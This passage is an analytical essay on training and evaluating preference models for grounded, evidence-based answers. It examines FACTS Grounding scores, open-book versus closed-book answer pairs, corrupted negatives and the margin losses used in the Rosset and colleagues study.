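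The same limit applies to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Nie and colleagues found many unsupported reasoning steps behind supported answers. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those steps and kept the hardest of five for each case. The smaller of two models answered these questions unfaithfully 59% of the time. Someone checking only the final answer would have accepted the original response and missed the misreading behind it.

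A support check can't detect false information in the source passages. A quotation fully supports GopherCite's claim that Red Bull gives people wings, so the claim would score 100% on both recall and precision. Catching such a claim requires documents other than the ones used to write the answer. Xie and colleagues look up new documents for each claim using a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts. Their check is therefore closer to measuring truthfulness than groundedness, though it can still fail when the wider web repeats the error.

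Passages can also be true but insufficient. In the ferry example, suppose the search had returned only the announcement of the last crossing. "The ferry made its last crossing in March 2020" would be a faithful answer with perfect citations, but it wouldn't explain why the ferry closed. Li and colleagues include a similar error, the unintentional omission, among those they write into rejected answers. Nothing in the text is false, but a key point is missing. A support check can't detect a missing claim, so someone has to check separately whether the passages contain enough to answer the question and whether the answer addresses it.

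### How often strong models stray from a document

The most direct recent figures come from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which a model gets a document and a request and must write a long answer from the document alone. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that it has 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. People wrote the requests, which cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law but don't require mathematics or expert knowledge. In the test described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), judge models first disqualify any answer that doesn't fulfil the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining answers.

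*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The table shows eight models' results as of December 2025, next to their scores on a separate set of short factual questions that they had to answer from memory.

| Model | Long answers from a document | Short answers from memory |
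|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the requests, but the share of its claims that were unsupported could be lower. If a model gets each claim right 96% of the time, with independent errors, about a third of its ten-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. Some of the failures were evasive answers rather than invented claims.

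Knowing a lot and sticking to a document are different skills. The o3 model did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when answering from memory, but far worse when answering from a document. A developer who chose the most knowledgeable model to write open-book answers could easily end up with one that ignores the passages.

These scores are less certain than their margins of two or three points suggest, because the judges make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 of which people had rated as grounded. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 42 of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. Passing every answer would have matched the human ratings more often than either judge did, but would have missed all the ungrounded answers.

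If the judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never strayed would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro might be much closer to perfect than its 74% suggests. But the error rates were probably somewhat different there, because at the same rates a model that strayed in every answer would still score about 42%, and o3 scored less than that. Evasive answers could explain part of the difference. The scores are probably better for ranking models than for estimating how often they stray, but the ranking may also be biased. The top four models all come from the two companies whose models are the judges, and models tend to favour their own output. Using two judges reduces that bias but doesn't remove it.

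The change of judges also explains why the scores look worse than before. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early leader under the original three judges, scored 83.6% on the same requests.

Tasks with short answers give higher figures because each answer has fewer chances to go wrong. On the news questions that Nie and colleagues used, the judge model rated 87.2% of the answers from a model with about seven billion parameters as supported by the article. FACTS Grounding is the closer comparison for the long answers in preference pairs.

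### When the best answer is partial, or a refusal

Models are bad at detecting when they lack the evidence to answer. In tests for *Sufficient Context* (2024), every model often gave a wrong answer when the passages were insufficient, even though it could have declined. The models also declined less often with retrieved passages than without them. Passages seem to make a model more confident even when they don't contain the answer, which is a problem for a method that treats the answer written with passages as the better one.

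The positive should answer as much of the question as the passages cover and name any gap that remains, as the workweek answer did by stating that no study had looked at seven-day weeks. In their guidelines, Rosset and colleagues also favour answers that convey what is uncertain and why, and partial answers that acknowledge what they left out.

If the passages contain nothing useful, a plain refusal should be preferred only when the closed-book answer is invented. If the closed-book answer is correct, the label the method assigns automatically is wrong, and the pair should be dropped or reversed. Telling these cases apart requires checking the closed-book answer against outside sources, which reduces the method's savings.

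A refusal is also different from a vague answer. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges too. Every word is grounded, so the answer would get a perfect score on a support check. FACTS Grounding disqualifies it because it leaves out details that the report contains. Any filter that selects open-book answers as preferred examples needs a similar rule, or it will favour short answers that avoid specifics.

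A model that declines more questions than another isn't necessarily more reliable on the ones it answers. In another part of the same benchmark, models answered hard questions with a search tool. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 22.2% of them and got 89.7% of the rest right, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% and got 87.6% of the rest right.

### How filtering changes the training set

Keeping only fully supported answers also filters the questions, and can quickly reduce their number. Khan and Bhuyan gave their baseline model 500 questions that each have many correct answers, and told it to reply "I don't know" if the passages fell short. The model gave that reply to 186 questions and broke the citation format on another 73, leaving 241 usable answers. Across all their models and question sets, the refusal rate ranged from 15% to 52%. They warn that the surviving claims are a filtered sample, and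 that a model would look better than it is if it skipped the questions whose answers are hardest to cite.

The same happens to a training set. The questions that survive are mostly those where one search finds a passage that states the answer. The model could also have answered many of them from memory, since a question is more likely to survive when the model's knowledge agrees with the passages and there is little to get wrong. A preference model learns least about evidence from these pairs, because they contain few conflicting sources or incomplete passages and may include no cases where an honest refusal is preferred to a confident invention. It would then have little basis for scoring answers in the cases where users most need a warning.

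Filtering also lowers the average length of the answers. If each claim passes the check 95% of the time, an answer with three claims passes 86% of the time and one with twelve claims passes 54% of the time. The filter therefore removes thorough answers more often, even when their claims are as accurate as those in short answers. If the developer filters only the open-book answers, the closed-book answers keep their full range of lengths, and length can become a style cue.

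Some of this is avoidable. Choosing the best of several answers to each question keeps hard questions in the set, because each answer is compared only with others to the same question. Repairing a long answer instead of dropping it keeps its supported claims. Before generating any answers, a developer can also sort the questions by whether their passages are sufficient, then reserve a fixed share of the training set for partial answers and refusals. These still need their own check, since they can wrongly state that the passages don't contain the answer.

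## What the grounded answer is paired with

What a preference model learns from an open-book answer depends on the rejected answer, even if the open-book answer passes every check on its evidence. The margin loss and the Bradley-Terry loss both use only the difference between the two answers' scores, so whatever the answers share cancels out.

A simplified scorer shows the effect. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ counts features of an answer and $w$ holds a weight for each feature. As long as a pair has a loss above zero, training moves the weights in the direction of

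$$\phi(x^+) - \phi(x^-)$$

A simple preference model might score an answer by a weighted sum of its counts of citations, figures and false claims. If the preferred open-book answer has six citations, five figures and no false claims, and the rejected closed-book answer has none of the three, the difference is (6, 5, 0). Training then raises the weights on citations and figures and leaves the weight on false claims unchanged. If the rejected answer is instead a corrupted copy of the open-book one, with as many citations and figures but three false claims, the difference is (0, 0, −3), so training lowers only the weight on false claims. Real preference models aren't weighted sums, but the choice of rejected answer affects them in much the same way.

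### Making the rejected answers

ChatGPT writes the closed-book negative from memory. Comparing it with the grounded answer should isolate the value of evidence, but the two prompts also contain different instructions, and the passages add citation marks, names and figures to the grounded answer. A cleaner comparison would use the same instructions for both answers and remove only the passages and the request to cite them.

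The corrupted answer comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it differs from the good answer only in truth if the rewrite changes nothing else. A single prompt gives the language model the question, the evidence and a good answer, and tells it to list the answer's factual claims, corrupt some of them believably (by inverting their meaning, changing numbers or swapping in related concepts), and rewrite the answer around the corrupted claims. This method worked best of those Rosset and colleagues tried, because chat models tend to resist a plain request for false information.

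The two printed examples show how much the corrupted versions vary. One question asks for an English equivalent of "only iron can cut iron", and the only change to the answer is from "it takes one to know one" to "it takes one to know none". The other asks about the environmental harm from aluminium coffee pods. The original answer lists six numbered harms. The corrupted version is plain prose, about 30% shorter, and includes the claim that transporting the pods pollutes the air "but in a good way". This version is obviously wrong, and a preference model could distinguish it from the original by the missing numbered list alone.

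The original coffee answer also claims a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease that research has not established, so the preferred answer is flawed too. Corruption can also make an answer more accurate, because inverting a false claim makes it true.

Bing gave the researchers too little control over relevance to produce answers from irrelevant passages, so they switched to MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions with labels for relevant passages. A model called ANCE turns each text into a vector, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The good evidence for a question is the nearest documents plus any labelled relevant, and the bad evidence comes from documents below a relevance threshold. ChatGPT writes the rejected answer from the bad evidence under the strict prompt.

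When ChatGPT is given useless passages and told not to use outside knowledge, it can either summarize material that doesn't answer the question or admit that the passages don't help. The prompt doesn't specify which. If many of the rejected answers are of the second kind, the preference model learns to score honest refusals low. Ranking the refusal lower is correct in these pairs, since the preferred answer has good evidence, but the model may also score refusals low on questions where a refusal is the best answer.

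This rule also produces pairs in which raw passages replace answers. A relevant passage, or an answer written from good evidence, should be preferred to an irrelevant passage. In total, the rule adds six texts to each of about 44,000 questions.

For the relevance rule, the rejected text is a real answer to a similar question. Rosset and colleagues look up the ten nearest Stack Exchange questions, excluding near-paraphrases, which yields about 40 candidate answers for each original question. They sample from these in proportion to upvotes, so the rejected answers tend to be popular. If the preferred answer also comes from the forum, length and style are poor clues, and the preference model has to rely on whether the answer fits the question. If ChatGPT wrote the preferred answer, the model can again use authorship to tell the two apart.

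The community answer with the fewest votes is the easiest negative to find, but pairing it with an open-book answer does little to isolate any one difference. It may have few votes because it is wrong, rude, off-topic or just late, and it can differ from the open-book answer in authorship, length, tone and citations all at once.

### What people preferred

Annotators compared samples of these pairs on a six-point scale without ties, and GPT-4 judged the same types of pair. The table shows how often the annotators and GPT-4 chose the open-book answer. The last column shows how often annotators chose the closed-book answer when it was paired with the same kind of negative.

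| Rejected answer | Pairs | Open-book preferred, people | Open-book preferred, GPT-4 | Closed-book preferred, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | 556 | 57.4% | 71.2% | Not applicable |
| Corrupted answer | 556 | 74.5% | 93.2% | 71.9% |
| Answer to a related question | 422 | 83.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Lowest-voted community answer | 134 | 88.8% | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer from irrelevant passages | 200 | 89.0% | 91.6% | Not tested |

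The 57.4% is unlikely to be chance. If the pairs are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.574 \times 0.426}{556}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 62%. People did prefer the open-book answer, but only slightly. On a ten-point scale they scored it 0.5 points higher on average, compared with a gap of 3.4 points over answers from irrelevant passages.

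Annotators' mistakes probably hide some of the open-book answer's advantage. Annotators chose it over an answer to a different question only 83.9% of the time, although that choice should nearly always be obvious. If they pick the better of two answers 84% of the time, a result of 57.4% would mean that the open-book answer was really better in about 61% of pairs. (The 73% agreement between WebGPT's raters implies almost the same error rate.) Always labeling the open-book answer as preferred would therefore still be wrong for about four in ten pairs.

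The higher figures in the table mostly reflect how bad the rejected answers are. Closed-book answers beat the same rejected answers nearly as often as grounded ones did, and did slightly better against answers to related questions. The largest difference between the two is against the lowest-voted community answers, at 6.7 points, or nine pairs out of 134. The 88.8% figure therefore does not show that evidence makes answers much better.

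People were also much worse than GPT-4 at rejecting corrupted answers, perhaps because the errors were believable, or because GPT-4 easily detects the kind of error that ChatGPT inserts. People chose the corrupted answer over the most upvoted community answer in 39% of pairs, apparently because its fluent writing made up for much of the false content.

### The 70% rule

Rosset and colleagues removed a type of pair from the training set if people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. Open-book against closed-book missed that threshold by more than 12 points, or about six standard errors. They attribute this to ChatGPT often knowing enough to answer well without the search results. If they had relied on GPT-4 instead of people, the pair would have passed at 71.2%.

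Yet the researchers' inventory of training data includes 35,000 questions under the groundedness principle, with two extra answers for each. These are presumably the open-book and closed-book answers, but they may not have been paired with each other in training. Both types beat low-voted community answers and answers to related questions in more than 80% of pairs, so both could have stayed in the training set as the preferred answers in those pairs. Or the researchers may have kept the pair of open-book and closed-book answers even though it failed their rule. Their main text still defines the principle by that pair, and it says that people confirmed every type of pair, which the appendix contradicts.

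The finished preference model's success is weak evidence that closed-book answers make good negatives. A small preference model's accuracy on held-out open-book and closed-book pairs fell from 77.7% to 76.4% when the groundedness data was added. That would be odd if the model had just trained on thousands of such pairs, although the test questions came from MS MARCO and the training questions from Stack Exchange. But when the model also received the passages, its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 69.5%.

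### When search makes a strong model's answer worse

One possible remedy is to choose questions that call for evidence. Rosset and colleagues compiled their 500 research questions for that purpose, yet human annotators preferred GPT-4's answer from memory to its search-assisted answer in 74.4% of pairs. Their percentages for this comparison are all multiples of 0.4, so there were probably 250 pairs. That gives a margin of error of about five points, which is too small for chance to explain the result.

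The search-assisted answers had problems besides irrelevant and inaccurate material. At least one annotator flagged 17.6% of them as unclear, compared with 3.2% of the answers from memory, and 13.6% as too narrow, compared with 6.8%. The search-assisted answers may have been narrower because the model built them around whatever it happened to find.

Another search-assisted variant did no better. GPT-4 corrected an answer that the smaller Vicuna-13B had written with search, and people preferred GPT-4's answer from memory 79.6% of the time. The choice of model mattered more than whether the answer had evidence. When both models answered from memory, people preferred GPT-4 to ChatGPT in 94.0% of pairs.

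The questions may not have needed much searching. The researchers describe them as recent and as requiring outside evidence, but the printed examples include how the Aztecs' location helped them conquer an empire and how William James's approach to reform differed from John Dewey's. These questions require analysis, but GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered both topics, so it may not have needed a search to answer them. A better test of whether a question belongs in the training set would be to have the model answer it without passages and see whether it fails.

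### Newer models with and without search

These results come from 2023, when search-assisted answering was fairly clumsy. More recent comparisons are more favorable to search, but they don't support a blanket rule either.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes from users of a public website who put a question to two anonymous models and picked the better answer. In the site's general chat section, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search competed against the same model without it. The researchers switched off the search version's inline citations so they wouldn't sway the vote. The 544 votes split almost evenly, with 143 for search, 156 for no search and 245 ties. The many ties suggest that a forced choice, like the one Rosset and colleagues required, gives many near-equal pairs arbitrary labels.

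Users preferred the search version for factual lookups, where its answers tended to include precise dates, names and statistics. For tasks such as editing a text, they leaned towards the version without search, though that difference could be due to chance.

In the site's section for search questions, the search-assisted answer won 126 votes and the answer from memory won 90, with 99 ties. Excluding ties, the search-assisted answer won 58% of the votes, almost the same as the 57.4% from 2023. This comparison isolates the effect of search less well than the one in general chat, because Gemini without search was compared with search models from several companies, so the result also depends on how good those models were.

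Citations may have inflated the votes for search in that section. Miroyan and colleagues checked the citations in about 800 conversations and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Citations that supported their claims were associated with a gain of 0.29 on the model's scale, and irrelevant ones with a gain of 0.27. This is a correlation, but it suggests that users reward citations with little regard to their content. The annotators in the 2023 check also saw citation marks, so part of the small open-book advantage could come from the marks. But they had instructions to consider whether the sources supported the claims, which may have reduced the effect.

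The most recent comparison, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, covers four models released between February and May 2026. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to each model and let it decide when to search. They then disabled search and repeated the prompts for which each model had searched. A judge model scored the answers on a scale up to 5. Each cell below gives the score with search, then without.

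| Model | Prompts with search | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

GPT-5.3-chat searched the least and improved the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 83% of the prompts, and its answers became slightly more complete but less factual and less relevant. Grok-4.3 searched nearly as often as Claude and still improved on all three measures, so frequent searching alone doesn't explain why Claude's answers became less factual and relevant.

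Developers could easily filter prompts by making search optional and creating an open-book and closed-book pair only when the model searches. With GPT-5.3-chat, this would remove 86% of the prompts, but the remaining labels would probably be much more reliable.

The data support only "probably", because an average gain doesn't show how often the open-book answer won, and each preference label depends on which answer in the pair won. The judge was also imprecise, since its scores fell within one point of human scores only 67% to 77% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces random error but not a consistent bias, such as a tendency to give higher scores to answers with many specifics.

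### Letting a judge choose

Labels assigned by construction can be wrong when having the evidence doesn't make an answer better. One alternative is to give both writers the same evidence and have a judge model pick the better answer. Zhang and colleagues did this for OpenGenAlign, using o3 as the judge. The dataset covers web questions with retrieved passages, BBC articles to summarize, and restaurant records to turn into descriptions. For the first version, RAG-Reward, they drew two models at random from a pool of 12 to answer each prompt. They told the judge, then o3-mini, to give more weight to hallucination and completeness than to wordiness and attribution.

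Both answers had the same passages, so neither can win just by having evidence. The preference model can learn what good use of evidence looks like, and its training data includes losing answers with citations. The labels also agree with people far more often, at 81% compared with 57.4% for the rule that open-book beats closed-book, though the two figures come from different questions and annotators.

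The dataset appears to add something that general preference data lacks. Zhang and colleagues trained one preference model on 50,000 general pairs and another on the same pairs plus 33,000 of their own. Accuracy on the OpenGenAlign test set rose from 74.0% to 86.0%, with no loss on RewardBench, a general benchmark for preference models. But o3 also labelled the test set, so the gain partly reflects closer agreement with o3.

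A test with known correct answers avoids that circularity. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write four answers to each question, and their preference model picked one. The questions require facts from several documents. On the HotpotQA question set, the score rose from 28.5 for a single answer to 39.3 for the chosen one, and on the harder MuSiQue set it rose from 8.7 to 15.0.

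Judging has its own weaknesses. Each pair takes several calls to a strong model. Two answers from different models also differ in style, so the preference model may learn to recognise the style of the model that writes better. The hallucination criterion gives the passages precedence whenever they conflict with the model's own knowledge. An answer that repeats a false passage could therefore beat one that corrects it, so these labels reward groundedness more than truthfulness.

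### Pairs recast from entailment data

Another source is existing labels that people made for a different purpose. An entailment dataset consists of short texts, claims, and human labels for whether a text supports a claim. *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment* (Naseem, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned six of these datasets into 1.8 million preference pairs. Each pair consists of two examples that share either the text or the claim but have different labels, and the supported example is the preferred one.

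If a text states that a bridge opened in 2012, the claim "the bridge opened before 2015" is preferred to "the bridge opened in 2020". Both claims are short sentences of the same kind, so length and layout do little to distinguish them. The other type of pair keeps the claim and changes the text. "The bridge opened before 2015" is preferred when it comes with a text that gives the date as 2012, and rejected when the text gives 2020. Because the claim is worded identically in both cases, the preference model can't separate them by the claim's style and has to use the evidence in the text.

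The drawback is that these claims aren't answers to anyone's question. A model trained on them learns whether a text supports a sentence, but nothing about whether the sentence is useful. The IBM researchers therefore added 0.7 million synthetic pairs of three types:

- In a question swap, the document and the answer stay the same, but the losing example has a different question about the same document.
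- In a "model-gap" pair, a stronger language model's answer beats a weaker one's, and both models have the document.
- In a "distill" pair, a known good answer beats one that a model wrote with its randomness turned up and that scored low on automatic checks of faithfulness to the document.

They then used each preference model to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open answering model, and had GPT-4 compare the results on 300 prompts. The model trained with entailment pairs alone improved on the original Mistral. Adding the model-gap pairs helped most, and the resulting model beat the entailment-only model by 62% to 23%.

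On TRUE, a benchmark for detecting text that departs from its source, the ranking was different. A preference model trained on entailment pairs alone scored 83.1 out of 100. With model-gap pairs, the score was 80.7, the lowest of all the variants. Naseem and colleagues think the model-gap pairs contribute more to general preference than to faithfulness. That makes sense, because a stronger model's answer is usually better in many ways, and support from the document is just one of them. Combining all the pair types gave the best score on TRUE, 84.3, but improved Mistral's answers less than the model-gap pairs did.

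Two examples show what happens when the training data cover only helpfulness or only faithfulness. In the first, someone asks for the water temperature at the mouth of the River Welland, which the supplied document doesn't mention. A Mistral model trained with a general helpfulness scorer answers "15 degrees Celsius", while the version trained with the IBM preference model replies that the document doesn't give the temperature. In the second, someone asks how the sperm whale got its name. After training with a scorer that measures only faithfulness, Mistral recites the whale's size from the document and never explains the name. The IBM version answers the question, though Naseem and colleagues concede that their preference model also sometimes favours faithfulness so heavily that it neglects whether the response answers the question.

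## Training a preference model on the pairs

Rosset and colleagues trained a series of preference models, adding one type of pair each time, so their results show roughly what each type contributes. They tested the models only on scoring finished answers and didn't use them to train an answering model.

### The model and its data

Most of the models start from Flan-T5 base, a Google language model with about 220 million parameters. The researchers used it as a *cross-encoder*, a network that takes several texts as one input, whereas the retrieval model ANCE processes each text separately. A cross-encoder can compare every word of the answer with every word of the question and, if the input includes the passages, with every word of the evidence. In principle, it can check whether Passage 4 contains a figure that the answer attributes to it. The researchers also trained a larger T5 model and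 two seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

| Type of pair | Questions | Texts added per question |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 905,000 | 3.4 |
| Answers to related questions | 905,000 | 37 |
| Groundedness | 35,000 | 2 |
| Corrupted answers | 50,000 | 1 |
| Relevant against irrelevant evidence | 44,000 | 6 |
| Merged answers | 69,000 | 1 |

Community answers make up nearly all of this data. Training samples questions uniformly at random, so a question with dozens of answers doesn't count more than one with two. Every model trains for 16,000 steps, slightly less than one pass through the data, so adding a type of pair doesn't add training time. Only about one in 26 Stack Exchange questions has groundedness data, but adding that data had a large effect.

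### Setting the margin

For two community answers with $v^+$ and $v^-$ upvotes, the margin is

$$\lambda = \log_{10}\frac{v^+}{v^-}$$

If the answers have 40 and 10 upvotes, the margin is 0.60. With 13 and 10, it is 0.11. The margin depends only on the ratio, so 400 upvotes against 100 also gives 0.60. So does 4 against 1, even though a lead of three votes could easily be luck.

Machine-written answers have no votes, so their pairs get a constant margin of 0.25, which corresponds to a vote ratio of about 1.8 to 1. One constant fits these pairs badly because people rated open-book answers only slightly above closed-book ones, but rated answers from relevant passages far above those from irrelevant ones. Under this loss, a larger margin keeps a pair in training for longer but doesn't make each update stronger. Using 0.25 everywhere trains the model to score nearly equal answers at least 0.25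 apart, and doesn't require a larger gap between good and bad answers.

For one of the Llama models, the researchers therefore tried margins based on GPT-4's scores. They gave GPT-4 all the answers to a question at once, and it wrote a critique of each and scored them from 1 to 100. The researchers kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least five points. Accuracy on held-out pairs of open-book and closed-book answers rose from 74.3% to 81.3%.

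The results for merged answers changed far more. With the constant margin, the Llama model scored the merged answer above the most upvoted community answer in 99.0% of pairs. With GPT-4's margins, it did so in 59.0%. People preferred the merged answer in 80.3% of a sample, so the model seems to overrate merged answers when trained with the constant margin and underrate them when trained with GPT-4's. The researchers suspect that the constant margin lets even large models overfit to machine style.

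### What each type of pair changed

The table shows the small T5 model's results as the training data grows. The second column gives its agreement with people on the 500 research questions. The model agrees if it gives the higher score to the answer that most annotators preferred. The next two columns show how often it scored a held-out open-book answer above a closed-book one, first given only the answers and then given the evidence too. The last column covers WebGPT's comparisons. Guessing would give 50% in each of these columns.

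| Training pairs | Agreement with people | Open over closed, no evidence | Open over closed, with evidence | WebGPT pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| + related questions | 34.2% | 77.7% | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| + groundedness | 56.5% | 76.4% | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| + corrupted answers | Not reported | 71.3% | 22.8% | 55.4% |
| + relevant against irrelevant evidence | 65.9% | 55.1% | 73.7% | 58.6% |
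| + merged answers | 66.8% | 53.4% | 79.0% | 58.1% |

The model trained on upvotes alone did worse than guessing at predicting people's preferences, which implies a consistent error. It favored answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, over answers from GPT-4. Rosset and colleagues had each preference model rank seven machine-written answers per question, and they report the average of one divided by the rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and so on). A random order gives 0.37. The upvote model gave 0.67 to text-davinci-003 and 0.22 to GPT-4. Adding related-question negatives roughly doubled the model's score for ranking forum answers but left its ranking of the machine-written answers almost unchanged.

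The groundedness data reversed the ranking, with 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for text-davinci-003. Training on corrupted answers then undid much of this change, bringing GPT-4 to 0.32 and text-davinci-003 to 0.41. This may be because every corrupted answer is machine-written and is the rejected answer in its pair, which could again train the model to score machine-written text lower. Training on the pairs with relevant and irrelevant evidence raised GPT-4 to 0.69. The effect of each type of pair therefore depends on what the model has already trained on, and the researchers tried only one training order.

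The paper's most prominent claim is that the finished model agrees with people more often than GPT-4 does, 66.8% of the time versus 65.4%. The lead is small, since each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point if each of the nine types of comparison had about 250 pairs. GPT-4 also gave tied scores in 8.9% of pairs. If the researchers counted ties as disagreements, giving half credit for each tie would raise GPT-4 to about 70%.

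The choice of comparisons also makes the test easier than it looks. A rule that ignored the text and always picked the system people preferred overall in that type of comparison, such as GPT-4 over ChatGPT, would agree with people about 71% of the time, more than either scorer. The rule can only be applied once people's overall preferences are known, but it shows that a model could do well here mostly by recognising which system wrote an answer. Recognising the system would help little in the two comparisons where people were almost evenly split, and the small model still agreed with them on 60.0% and 60.8% of those pairs, so it does pick up some differences between individual answers.

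GPT-4 is also a judge from 2023. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 newer preference models and judge models on long answers. Except on the reasoning questions, the models pick the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25%. A preference model with three billion parameters had the highest overall score, 74.9%, just above GPT-4.1 at 74.6%, so small preference models can still match strong judges.

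But on requests that rely on retrieved text, that small model scored only 57.3%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-4.1 and 77.5% for the best preference model, which has 70 billion parameters. Language models labeled these items, and the preferred answers were about 55% longer than the rejected ones on average, so some of the scores may reflect length.

### How much of the gain comes from evidence

The open-book answers may not explain the rise from 34.2% to 56.5%, because the groundedness data was also the first machine-written text in the training set. Until then, every training answer had come from a forum, while every test answer came from a language model. The new data included as many closed-book answers as open-book ones, and both kinds were good enough to win against weak community answers.

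The gains for different comparisons help distinguish the two explanations. If the model had mainly learned to score answers with evidence higher, it should have improved most on pairs where only one answer used search. The table averages the published figures by how many answers in each pair used search.

| Answers that used search | Types of comparison | Before groundedness data | After groundedness data | All pairs |
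|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 21.0% | 59.0% | 74.6% |
| One | 4 | 38.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% |
| Both | 3 | 36.5% | 51.6% | 62.8% |

The largest gain, 38 points, came in comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT when both answered from memory. Agreement there rose from 16.0% to 66.4%. A preference for evidence can't explain this gain, since neither answer used search. Agreement rose by 20 points even when GPT-4's answer from memory was compared with its search-assisted answer, although people usually preferred the one from memory.

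Most of the 22-point rise probably comes from training the model on good machine-written answers for the first time. The open-book and closed-book answers may not have been paired with each other in training, because that type of pair failed the 70% rule. Rosset and colleagues don't report a controlled comparison, which would require training one model with only the closed-book answers added and another with only the open-book answers, each paired with the same community answers.

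### Scoring with and without the passages

A preference model that gets only the question and the answer can still learn to judge whether the answer is on topic, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it gives names and dates or only generalities. It may also catch a claim that conflicts with something it learned in training, though a model with 220 million parameters can't store many facts. But it can't check whether Passage 4 supports the claim that cites it. If one version of the workweek answer gives a 35% higher risk of stroke and another gives 53%, both with the same citation, the text alone offers almost no reason to prefer either.

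Training can't fix this. Imagine two answers to a question about a court case: "the passages don't say" and "five years in prison". The refusal should win if the passages don't mention the sentence, and lose if they give it as five years. Suppose the training set contains both cases equally often. A model without the passages gives the refusal the same lead $g$ over the other answer each time, so its average margin loss is

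$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\lambda - g) + \max(0,\lambda + g)\big] \;\ge\; \lambda$$

With a margin of 0.25, a model without the passages in its input can't bring the loss below 0.25, which is the loss it gets by scoring the two answers equally. Adding the passages to the input lets the model bring the loss to zero, because the two cases look different.

This helps explain the odd pattern in the open-book and closed-book columns. Before training on any groundedness data, the model scored the open-book answer higher in 77.7% of pairs when it wasn't given the evidence. It couldn't yet have learned to reward support from passages, so it must have responded to something in the text of the answers, perhaps the extra length or the names and figures. After training on groundedness data, the rate was almost the same, at 76.4%.

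Accuracy without the evidence then fell to 71.3% with the corrupted answers and to 55.1% with the answers from irrelevant passages. Both kinds of negative look much like good open-book answers, with facts and often citations, so those features no longer help the model identify the preferred answer. The final accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing, which is arguably the right result for a model that can't see the passages. With the passages, the same model reached 79.0%.

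That 26-point gap is the best evidence that a preference model can learn to use its evidence, but it has several weaknesses. The labels come from the construction rule, and people agreed with that rule in only 57.4% of the pairs they checked. A scorer with perfect taste would therefore get well below 79% if the test pairs are similar. (The paper's inventory lists MS MARCO as the source of the test questions, while the description of the evaluation points to Stack Exchange.)

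The paper is also unclear about whether the closed-book answer was scored with the passages. If only the open-book answer was, the model could gain accuracy by giving a higher score to any input with passages in it, whatever they contain. In all eight models tested, adding the evidence raised accuracy exactly when it raised the open-book answer's score, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Readers could try to settle the question by running the published model, corbyrosset's *axiomatic_preference_model* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but its description page is empty, so they would have to guess how to format the evidence.

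In the row for corrupted answers, accuracy with the passages present was only 22.8%, meaning the model scored the open-book answer below the closed-book one in more than three-quarters of pairs. It may have learned to associate passages in the input with corrupted answers. In the next type of pair, both winners and losers have passages, so the presence of passages doesn't reveal which answer won, and accuracy with evidence recovered to 73.7%.

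The larger models didn't benefit from the passages on this test. The Llama model with constant margins got 74.3% without them and 72.1% with them. With GPT-4's margins, it got 81.3% without them and 73.3% with them. Perhaps a bigger model can reach this accuracy from style cues alone.

Evidence did help Llama on the other test, which pairs an answer from relevant passages with one from irrelevant passages. With constant margins, its accuracy rose from 90.3% to 97.1%. The small model's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 98.1%. These pairs are easy even without the passages, and people chose the intended answer only 89% of the time, so the last few points probably measure how well the models have learned the rule used to construct the pairs.

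### Two answers that both used search

In WebGPT's comparisons, people chose between two answers from a system that had searched the web. Both answers are open-book, so preferring open-book answers doesn't help a model pick the winner. Rosset and colleagues tested their model on the 17,622 pairs with a clear winner, without training on any of them.

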